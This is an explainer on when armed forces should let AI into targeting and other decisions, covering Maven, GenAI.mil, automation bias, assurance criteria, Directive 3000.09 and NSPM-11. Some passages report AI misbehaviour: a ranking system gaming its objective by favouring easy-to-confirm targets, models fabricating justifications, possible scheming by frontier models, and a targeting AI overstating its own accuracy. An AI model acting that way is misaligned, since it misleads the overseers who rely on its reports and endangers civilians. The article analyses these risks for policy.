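# When armed forces and security agencies should let AI systems into their decisions

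## What does it mean to let an AI system into a military decision?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, pick out objects in drone video, rank possible targets, plan operations and write paperwork. Some of these systems do one narrow job, such as finding vehicles in satellite images. Others run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can summarise documents, answer questions or draft plans on almost any subject. In most cases a person still makes the formal decision, but uses information and options that the software has helped prepare. The dispute is over what a force should know about a system before allowing it that influence, and which decisions it should not influence at all.

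Military writers describe decision-making as a loop. A commander and staff observe what is happening, orient themselves by working out what it means, decide, and act. The action changes the situation, and they observe again. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the AI products that companies and governments were proposing for this loop. These included tools for mapping friendly and enemy forces, generating alternative plans, pairing weapons with targets and forecasting whether a plan would succeed. All of these are decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend actions while a person formally decides.

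### One strike, step by step

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an invented but realistic strike that shows where the software is used in the decision.

Analysts ask the system to find and prioritise targets in their area. It combines intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles at one site, and social media posts in which civilians nearby mention unusual military movement. What the system collects and recognises at this stage limits every later step. In the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that Palantir builds for the US military, image-recognition software draws yellow boxes round possible targets and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a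 core military system*. An analyst can dispute a box, but may never consider a vehicle the software failed to mark. Another failure mode, or way the system can go wrong, is that an enemy feeds false signals to a sensor so that the system mistakes one object for another.

The system then presents a ranked list of targets. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian buildings. The analysts see this list after the software has already connected the intercepts with the vehicles and weighed one kind of evidence against another.

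A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. The system matches available aircraft or other platforms with munitions to find combinations that keep the risk to civilians and friendly forces low. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate. The commander, with a military lawyer, must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. The commander still has a real and hard decision to make, but the software selected which options to display and calculated the estimate of civilian harm.

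After approval, a crew releases the weapon, and software may influence the timing too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) that AI takes in the weather and the positions of US and allied forces, and suggests when to hit a target that someone else has selected. He also said that target lists are still made "independent of AI". That is hard to reconcile with *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), which reports that officials say they used Maven both to identify targets in Iran and to bomb them. Perhaps Michael meant something narrower by a target list than the phrase suggests.

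The last step in the loop is for staff to assess what the strike did. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop*, two articles for the US National Defense University, that this assessment often runs through the same data systems that informed the strike, so staff infer the outcome without observing it. If a classifier has mistaken a farm lorry for a missile launcher, it may later record that the strike destroyed a launcher.

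### What a ranked list leaves out

Suppose a system has 400 candidate sites and shows an analyst the top 20. The analyst studies all 20 carefully and rejects five. A person has judged every site that goes forward, but the cut-off eliminated 380 others without any human judgement.

When an AI system lists sites for closer examination, their order depends on what the system maximises. Suppose site A is 90 percent likely to be a military position, and the staff would give it an importance of 3 out of 10. Site B is only 50 percent likely to be one, but has an importance of 8. Multiplying likelihood by importance gives A a score of 2.7 and B a score of 4.0, so B should come first. But if training rewarded the system each time an analyst confirmed one of its suggestions, it would favour sites that are easy to confirm and put A first. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give this pattern, in which easy,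 low-value targets crowd out important ones, as an example of misalignment, in which a system pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intended. The error would be difficult to spot from the screen, because A is a sensible entry and the problem is that B is missing.

The wording of a system's output also matters. In an example from Probasco and colleagues, a system could present the same finding either as a 90 percent chance of an uprising or as a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of the past cases in which analysts saw certain indicators. The second version lets the reader ask how many past cases there were and whether this country resembles them.

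Annett and Giordano conclude that ranking, framing and narrowing constrain independent judgement even when the person keeps full authority. They argue this from how the systems work and offer no measurements. A fair objection is that human staffs have always filtered what a commander sees. But a commander can ask a staff officer what was left out and why, and the officer can usually answer. A language model asked the same question may produce a reason that had no part in the ranking. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models made up justifications of this kind, and other research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

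These problems get worse when people have to work quickly. Tom's Hardware relays a claim by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the agency then overseeing Maven, that the platform can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Twenty people sharing that output equally would have 72 seconds for each one. Such time pressure makes automation bias more likely. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. An analyst shows automation bias if they think the shape in a picture looks like a bus but approve it because the label reads "military vehicle, 94 percent".

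### Support, supervision and autonomy

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human decision once someone activates it. Probasco and colleagues argue that software that exercises physical control, such as by steering a missile in its last seconds of flight or coordinating a drone swarm, is not decision support because no person uses its output to make a decision. The distinction matters legally because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways read it, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support.

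Three phrases describe how much control a person has over the system. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. In the second of their articles, Annett and Giordano use five levels instead of three.

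| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the output |
| 2. Advisory | Prioritises options, predicts, shapes plans | Decides, relying partly on the system | Fewer options in view, and bias from the start |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts as it goes | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring |
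| 4. Conditional | Selects and executes actions within a defined mission | Sets the design and authorises the mission beforehand | Responsibility spread too thinly |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Escalation, and no clear answer to who commanded what |

Roughly, a human is in the loop at levels 1 and 2, on the loop at level 3, and out of the loop at levels 4 and 5. The hypothetical strike is at level 2.

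Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, which can happen at any level in the table, so the levels are not a scale of danger with decision support at the safe end. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship on the open sea is highly autonomous, but its designers can specify its job tightly and test it thoroughly. A level 2 system whose operators approve everything it suggests nominally has a human in the loop, but it may get less scrutiny in practice than the gun did.

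### Permission for a task

Admission here means permission for a named AI system to influence a named kind of decision, under stated limits. A usable permission might allow one model to rank vehicle sightings for review by a trained analyst, in one region, with one set of sensors, until the next software update. Because admission is this specific, it makes little sense to ask whether a force should trust a given model in general.

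Suppose the same language model is used in three jobs and misreads one message in a hundred, for instance by mistaking a report of fighters leaving a village for one of fighters arriving.

A model that misreads 1 percent of messages might misread one about a village. If an analyst uses the model to summarise the day's reports, the summary will contain a false sentence, but the analyst can check it against the original message and may only need to correct it. If the model ranks targets, the misreading pushes the village up the list. The analyst sees a position and a confidence figure, and would have to trace the score back to that one message to find the mistake. If the model can release a weapon, the misreading can lead to an attack on the village without anyone reviewing the decision. A test that established the 1 percent error rate might be enough to justify using the model for summaries,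 but it would leave almost everything about the other two uses unanswered.

Troops also have less chance to check an AI system's output when they are beyond a base's defended perimeter. The US Navy plans to run language models on warships and with Marine expeditionary units, and the models must work even when an enemy has jammed or cut communications, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Without communications, a team can't send a doubtful result to headquarters for a second opinion.

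Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use, so the evidence has to match that use. Tests showing that a model finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston provide assurance for using it there. Probasco and colleagues point out that the same model might not perform well on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Those places are outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which tests have shown it to work.

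General-purpose models make this approach harder to apply because they will attempt nearly any task. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of a "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts about countries, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to an uncrewed vehicle, all through one chat window. They worry that operators will use such a tool for tasks on which nobody has tested it, though they do not object in principle to language models in decision support.

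A tool for drafting text may already have come close to setting off a military operation without anyone deciding to let it into that kind of decision. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes to the Pentagon an account of an AI-assisted intelligence report that wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons and nearly led US forces to board it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, said that an analyst had apparently used a chatbot, a tool not necessarily designed for targeting. The public details are thin, and Lynch was himself relying on press reports.

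Some commands set permissions for AI task by task. Army Cyber Command is building AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, to defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that his staff ask for each task whether the agent should do it alone or a human should check it, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said all the work has a human in the loop for now.

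### How much is already in use

The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial language models, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials like to compare its growth with the 80,000 people who used AI anywhere in the department before the launch, a figure that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gives in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Two months after opening, GenAI.mil had passed one million unique users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

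In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million of 3.5 million people were using AI "every day". That is almost certainly too high, because later that month the Department of War (2026) put the number who had *ever* used the platform at just over 1.6 million. The newest figures are weekly. In September Stanley reported up to 2 million users a week, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a slightly higher number. Two million is about 57 percent of Michael's total for the workforce. All these counts come from the department itself, and they cover everything from a single question to daily reliance.

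Much of the use is office work. Michael's examples were job descriptions and a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200.

Maven has fewer users but is much closer to the use of force. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Officials told Terrill that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations. It has also spread into logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Beyond Maven, The Decoder reports that the Army is testing AI in its Next Generation Command and Control system, and that a Navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. An agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100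 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The reports give the time saved but do not compare the quality of the work. Other countries use AI as well. The Decoder reports that NATO members use it to track Russia's shadow fleet of oil tankers, and that Israel used it to sift intercepted communications before its war with Iran.

Access to these platforms tends to be granted organisation by organisation. Until October 2026, the Marine Corps's Maven licence covered only certain commands, on one classified network. Terrill reports that the new licence lets every Marine Corps command open accounts on any network its people are allowed to use. The Marine Corps said it would publish its implementation plan separately.

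## What conditions for entry have been proposed?

Most proposals for admitting AI to military decisions use some mix of three tests. Engineers must have reduced the risk of failure, including failures nobody foresaw. Operators must have good reason to trust the system's support. People must judge better with the system than without it. Different groups argue for each test, and no single author or institution seems to have first proposed the three as a set.

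### Engineered risk

To pass this test, developers have to show that a system fails rarely enough, and does little enough damage when it fails, for the decision it will influence. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, say that developers should show this with a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim might be that the system mistakes fewer than one in 100 civilian lorries for missile launchers, in daylight and in one region. The evidence is the test results, and the argument explains why results from a test range should hold in the field.

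Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part when the system is an AI agent. An agent chooses its own sources and remembers earlier sessions, so after a few weeks it may behave differently from the way it did in testing, even if nobody has changed the software. They conclude that evidence could still support narrow claims like the one about lorries, given good enough methods, but not a broad claim about how the whole system behaves. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) ties assurance claims to completion criteria and approval gates, which its authors expect to speed up fielding.

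Unforeseen failures are harder to assess than those testers foresaw and can count. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that engineers train neural networks instead of writing out their rules, so they can't inspect the code to learn what a network will do in a new situation. Evidence about unforeseen failures therefore has to be about containment, meaning whether staff would notice a failure and could switch the system off and carry on without it.

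A high average score would not pass this test if nobody had looked at the worst case. Test results from the vendor alone would also be weak evidence, but a government may have little else. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of more than 100 people. The practitioners in it agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems.

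Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, could also fail because they are misaligned. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) treats scheming, which roughly means a model secretly pursuing its own aims, as a possible sign that the model is neither reliable nor governable enough.

### Justified operator trust

The best-known version of this test comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its final report, takes the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard. Under that standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for confidence must be. The commission wanted those responsible for using AI to work out how much confidence in it is enough for the circumstances.

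In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose that the tolerable error rate for an AI system should depend on the job it does.

The commission used "confidence" broadly, to include that of leaders, Congress and the public. For operators, the relevant idea is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. A trial could test for this by giving operators a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and recording which ones they accept. The system fails if they accept both kinds at the same rate, however much they like it. It also fails if they ignore good advice, since, as the commission noted, people both over-trust and under-trust machines. Some writers would measure trustworthiness by whether troops adopt a system, an approach described in War on the Rocks, but troops may use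 a system out of habit, so adoption alone doesn't show that their trust is justified.

Operators also need accurate information about how reliable the system is. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a targeting algorithm that put its own success rate at 90 percent when the true rate was nearer 25 percent. An operator who relied on it as much as that estimate suggested would have been wrong about three times in four.

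### Improved judgement

The most direct evidence for this test would come from giving similar staffs the same problem and the same time, some with the system and some without, and scoring their decisions. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* instead calls time the most compelling measure of AI in targeting, though it also says that AI must not replace the warfighter's judgement. Saved time can improve a decision if staff use it to consider more options, but their judgement is no better if they produce the same poor plan in ten minutes instead of three hours.

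Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI changes how commanders form judgements instead of simply adding to them. They start from what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly, which commanders develop by practice. Automation bias leads commanders to defer to AI instead of practising that skill. When everyone uses the same models, a force also loses the variety of views that would let somebody notice what the models miss.

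This argument is theoretical, but it implies that evaluators would also have to test staff months later with the system switched off, because a one-day trial could show better decisions while missing a slow loss of skill.

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, an earlier paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a more preventive approach. It recommends limiting AI's part in decision-making to preserve human judgement, and involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on.

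### How the main proposals differ

The commission wrote for whole departments, whereas CSET's more recent proposal, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), is for commanders. Commanders would check whether a system's scope is clear, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how people and machine perform together. They would then set the time, place and context in which staff may use the system, and staff would adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Operators involved in lethal operations would take qualifying exams, and units would renew their certification regularly.

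This fits the idea of admission as permission for a named use, but it gives a lot of discretion to a commander who may badly want the tool. Probasco and colleagues themselves warn that organisations can rely too heavily on decision support in extreme situations, when their tolerance for risk is high. A commander could loosen the limits in those same situations.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, proposed criteria for nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), published in the *Texas National Security Review*. He considers a use less risky if one or more of six conditions hold:

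- Mistakes have minor consequences, as in predicting when a part needs replacing.
- Companies are pursuing something similar, so there is experience to draw on.
- People have time to review the output, as they do with targets planned in advance but not with targets picked in real time.
- Staff can check the output against a clear truth, which they can't do when a system guesses at an enemy's intent.
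- The rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails.
- Some independent mechanism can limit the worst consequences of a failure.

Lin argues that these conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should consider how many are met. But the count can mislead. A tool that plans flight paths for nuclear cruise missiles might meet every condition except minor consequences, while a tool that drafts routine reports might meet every condition except a clear truth to check against. Both meet five of the six conditions, but an error in a flight path could do far more harm than an error in a report. Lin offers the list as a guide to relative risk. For example, he says an AI system for launching missiles would be less risky if there were a way to disable an accidental launch, but that this does not mean anyone should build such a system.

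Browne and Bailey propose five gates: alignment with the commander's intent, justified confidence, governance, data and human readiness. A system has to reach a minimum standard on each, so excellent data can't make up for untrained operators. They would let an urgently needed system through with a known shortfall if the force took steps to manage it, but they also say that a low score on alignment or confidence should sometimes stop deployment altogether. Their standards are imprecise. For example, they would hold back a model that made things up in 10 percent of trials, but they don't work out what rate would be acceptable.

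| Proposal | Engineered risk | Operator trust | Human judgement | If one part is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | Stress tests, monitoring, designs that limit damage | Stronger grounds for greater dependence | AI should complement human understanding | Officials decide how much confidence is enough |
| Probasco and colleagues | Checks on scope and data | Exams for operators, certification for units | Training on human and organisational biases | The commander restricts time, place or context |
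| Lin | Most of the six conditions | Time to review the output | Not among the six conditions | Risk rises, with no fixed cut-off |
| Browne and Bailey | Alignment, data, test results | Training that calibrates trust | Performance of people and AI as a team | Assessors flag the gap, which may block entry |

The proposals are weakest on human judgement. All of them describe it as important, but none of the criteria in the table makes entry depend on a comparison between staff using the system and staff working without it.

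They also leave open who has to prove what. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body, puts the burden on those who want the system. In *The AI Danger In the Making*, it urges Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical applications unless it has safeguards for human oversight and against manipulation, and has been carefully tested. By contrast, a Pentagon risk guide on the Tradewind AI site consists of questions that are explicitly not go/no-go criteria. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that organisations need clear thresholds for pausing, restricting or removing a tool after deployment, and should specify what a human reviewer is expected to verify.

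### Passing two tests and failing the third

One good test would not be enough, because a reliable system may not earn trust, and reliable, trusted advice may not improve decisions. Three hypothetical systems illustrate this.

Suppose a convoy planner recommends supply routes. Staff know from months of records that it does well on main roads and badly in the mountains, so they overrule it in the mountains. Convoys lose fewer lorries than before. But the planner keeps every unit's position in one database that a contractor's network can reach, so a single intrusion would expose them all. The staff are right to trust the planner's routes and make better decisions with them, but the planner fails on engineered risk.

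Suppose a system finds hidden missile launchers. Its developers have tested it thoroughly, and drone crews check every site it suggests, which limits the harm from its mistakes. In a trial, analysts classify about 90 of 100 sites correctly with the system and 80 without it. But the screen shows "95 percent" beside every site. Of the 100 sites, 90 are ordinary, and the system is correct for 95 percent of those. The other 10 are camouflaged, and it is correct for only 40 percent of them. The analysts accept every answer, and they score well only because camouflage is rare (85.5 correct plus 4, or 89.5). If half the sites were camouflaged, accepting every answer would give them about 68 correct. They can't tell which sites to doubt, so the system fails the condition on operator trust.

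The final hypothetical case is a tool that drafts plans for moving a brigade. Its failures are rare and contained, and officers know that nine in ten of its plans are workable and how to spot the tenth. Because a decent plan arrives within minutes, they stop developing alternatives. In an exercise where the enemy does something unusual, they make worse choices than a staff working without the tool. The tool fails on judgement, partly because it is reliable. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College, relays an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because users' attention drifts and their skills decay.

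### The human baseline

None of these tests requires perfection. If a force rejects a system, people keep making the decisions with existing methods, and they make mistakes too. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian casualties by identifying targets better than people do. According to The Western Journal, he cited an analysis that attributed roughly half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to misidentification.

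That figure, which comes second-hand, is a good reason not to treat human judgement as a safe default. But it is a share of casualties, not an error rate, because it leaves out how many identifications were correct. It also implies that flawless identification would have prevented at most about half of those casualties.

Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few existing military models, apart from those built on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Forces still use them to structure decisions and challenge assumptions. It would be inconsistent to require proof that an AI planning tool works when nobody required it for the model being replaced. But a force that has never measured its own error rate has nothing to compare the new tool with, and would have to start by testing its analysts.

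Assessing engineered risk means comparing the failures of the old process with those of the new one, including the worst cases of both. Assessing trust means comparing the system with whatever the operator would otherwise rely on, such as a colleague's reading of the same image. Assessing judgement means comparing staff who use the system with the same staff working without it.

A single error rate can hide an increase in one kind of mistake in these comparisons. Suppose analysts review 1,000 sites, of which 100 are military. On their own they find 70 of the 100 and wrongly flag 18 of the 900 civilian sites, making 48 mistakes. With the system they find 90 and wrongly flag 27, making 37 mistakes. The total falls, but nine more civilian sites are flagged. That may be a good result if commanders use the list to choose where to send a drone for another look, but it may be a terrible one if they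 use it to choose bombing targets.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many sites are reviewed. If the system lets the same analysts review 10,000 sites with the same share of civilian sites, even a much lower false-alarm rate of 1 percent would put 90 civilian sites on the list, five times as many as before.

The baseline also has to include the errors that people catch. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational US nuclear command computer and set off a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to recognise the mistake.

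## What do the rules in force require?

The Pentagon's most detailed rules on machine decisions apply to weapons, and most of the systems described so far are not weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs how the US military develops, tests and fields weapons that can act with some independence. Software that ranks targets for a commander comes under looser memos, principles and doctrine, some of them unpublished.

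### What Directive 3000.09 asks of a weapon

The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive doesn't define an appropriate level, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained. Without a definition, a tester can hardly fail a weapon for falling below that level. There is still a case for leaving it open, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles and a drone that searches for lorries need different amounts of human attention.

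Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior." The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get more input from its operator. Before the armed forces deploy a weapon that needs senior approval, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

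This is close to the test of engineered risk, including its requirement for containment. The Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so the rule does not require the lowest possible risk. The Department gives no figure for acceptable levels, and an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

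Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check the test results, the operators' training, the controls for switching the weapon off and a legal review.

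An approval is much like permission for a named use, because it covers only what the officials reviewed. The weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it in a substantially different environment or against different targets.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

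### Where decision support falls

Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive as leaving out decision support, and its text mostly supports this reading. It does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", nor to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that decision support also performs, such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and prioritizing selected targets. So the same function can fall inside or outside the directive, depending on whether the software is part of a weapon system.

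Suppose engineers train a program to recognise missile launchers and install it in three places.

| Where the program runs | Who selects the target | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| An armed drone that attacks the launchers it finds | The drone | Testing, training and two rounds of senior approval |
| An armed drone that highlights launchers for its operator | The operator | Testing and training, without senior approval |
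| A headquarters server that ranks sites for analysts | The analysts and the commander | Nothing, if the server is not part of a weapon system |

If the program mistakes a certain kind of farm lorry for a launcher, it will do so in all three places. The headquarters version may do the most damage because its ranked list can shape the strikes of a whole command, whereas a drone is limited by the weapons it carries.

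The usual defence of this arrangement is that a person reviews the list before any strike. That is a good reason to treat the server differently from the autonomous drone, but a weak reason to exempt it from testing. The directive's distinction depends on whether an operator keeps control over the choice of target, not on how carefully the operator chooses, so an analyst who spends 72 seconds on each suggestion and accepts them all has still formally selected every target.

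A lawyer might try to bring a targeting platform under the directive by arguing that the platform is part of a weapon system. The directive takes that term from the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines it broadly enough to include equipment that supports a weapon. If the argument succeeded, the testing rules would apply to the platform, but the senior review would not, as long as operators still chose the targets. The meaning of the directive's central term, "autonomous weapon", is also disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a piece for the legal site Just Security, Tan (2026) describes the lack of agreement as a critical gap and calls for an update to the definitions.

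The directive also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in US drone operations abroad.

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover some of what the directive leaves out. Under one of them, reliability, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its life. A vehicle detector can meet that standard fairly easily, but a general chatbot with 2 million weekly users probably can't unless somebody defines its uses one by one.

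Rules can also govern the decision instead of the weapon. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits. This rule covers decision support directly, but because it says "solely", an officer could comply by giving the output only a quick glance. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the policy, including its prohibitions, where other law and government-wide policy allow. The chief AI officer must document the reasons.

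### The update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The latest public version is still the one dated 25 January 2023, so nobody outside the government can confirm whether the update is finished or say what it changes.

An unpublished change is possible, because the Pentagon had already made one to its targeting doctrine in April. That doctrine sets out the official procedures US forces use to decide what to attack, so it matters more to a targeting cell than the directive does. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the document is unclassified but not publicly released. The only public edition dates from 2018.

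The revised doctrine says that in current practice a human in the loop initiates actions. In a new chapter on the future, it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

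A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the chapter's account can both be true, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. But the official's assurance doesn't restrict what commanders may do later.

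### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update to the directive. The memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It covers AI of every kind, including decision support, which the directive does not cover.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains that Memorandum 11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. Memorandum 11 also rescinded the associated guidance. The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had banned certain uses of AI and set minimum practices for high-impact ones, including risk assessment, testing and operator training.

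The new policy's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay." Under adaptation, they should use commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers.

The assurance pillar requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each word. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Most tests can't show this, because they establish performance only within those conditions. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which comes close to a requirement against misalignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system.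 The memorandum also orders testing, but of these four qualities, it requires testing to assure only reliability. It sets no pass mark and doesn't specify who may refuse a system that performs badly.

Assurance here also means that agencies must ensure no company or adversary can switch off, degrade or materially alter an AI system that forces depend on without the government's approval. This provision bears on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The concern is sensible, since a unit could be in serious trouble if a supplier disabled its planning tool during a battle. But guaranteeing that a system will stay available does not show that its advice is sound.

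The accountability pillar covers a narrow set of duties. It forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for meeting "these obligations." As written, the passage does not specify who is accountable for a bad target recommendation abroad, although the ordinary chain of command still applies. The memorandum mentions human oversight once, in a complaint that competitors show little regard for it.

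The order left much of the detail for later. By 3 September, officials were to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for computing resources that included an AI test range. By 3 October, they were to prepare a training curriculum, a strategy for AI risk management and standard methods for testing. Standard methods and a test range could help with the lack of independent testing capacity that practitioners described to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. They could also remain partly secret, because the order allows classified versions.

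The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to get the best AI to troops and intelligence officers while ensuring responsible use. Some outside groups also responded favourably. Writing for an AI policy advocacy group, Rocco welcomed the updated military policies and the push to hire technical talent in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

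Critics doubted that the protections would have much effect. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two of its experts, takes a middle position and looks to Congress for the next step.

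Supporters of the memorandum can fairly cite the testing it requires, while critics can point out that it removed an existing set of minimum practices before agencies had written new ones. Whether it weakened the rules in substance depends largely on the governance policy due in September. The memorandum creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so outsiders would have little recourse if agencies ignored it.

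### What Congress has ordered

A statute is harder for the Pentagon to revise than its own directives. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, has three provisions that bear on when AI systems can be let into decisions.

Section 1533 required the Pentagon to form a team from several of its offices by June 2026 to assess the AI models it uses, and requires it to develop a common framework for these assessments by June 2027. The section comes closest to filling the gap in Directive 3000.09, because it covers models in general and not just those in weapons. But a duty to assess a model does not determine what happens when the model does badly.

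Section 1535 requires a steering committee on the future of AI, which was due by April 2026. The committee must look ahead to more advanced systems, including any that match human abilities across most tasks, and advise on how the department should evaluate and govern them. Section 6603 concerns the use of AI by the intelligence agencies, which Directive 3000.09 largely does not cover.

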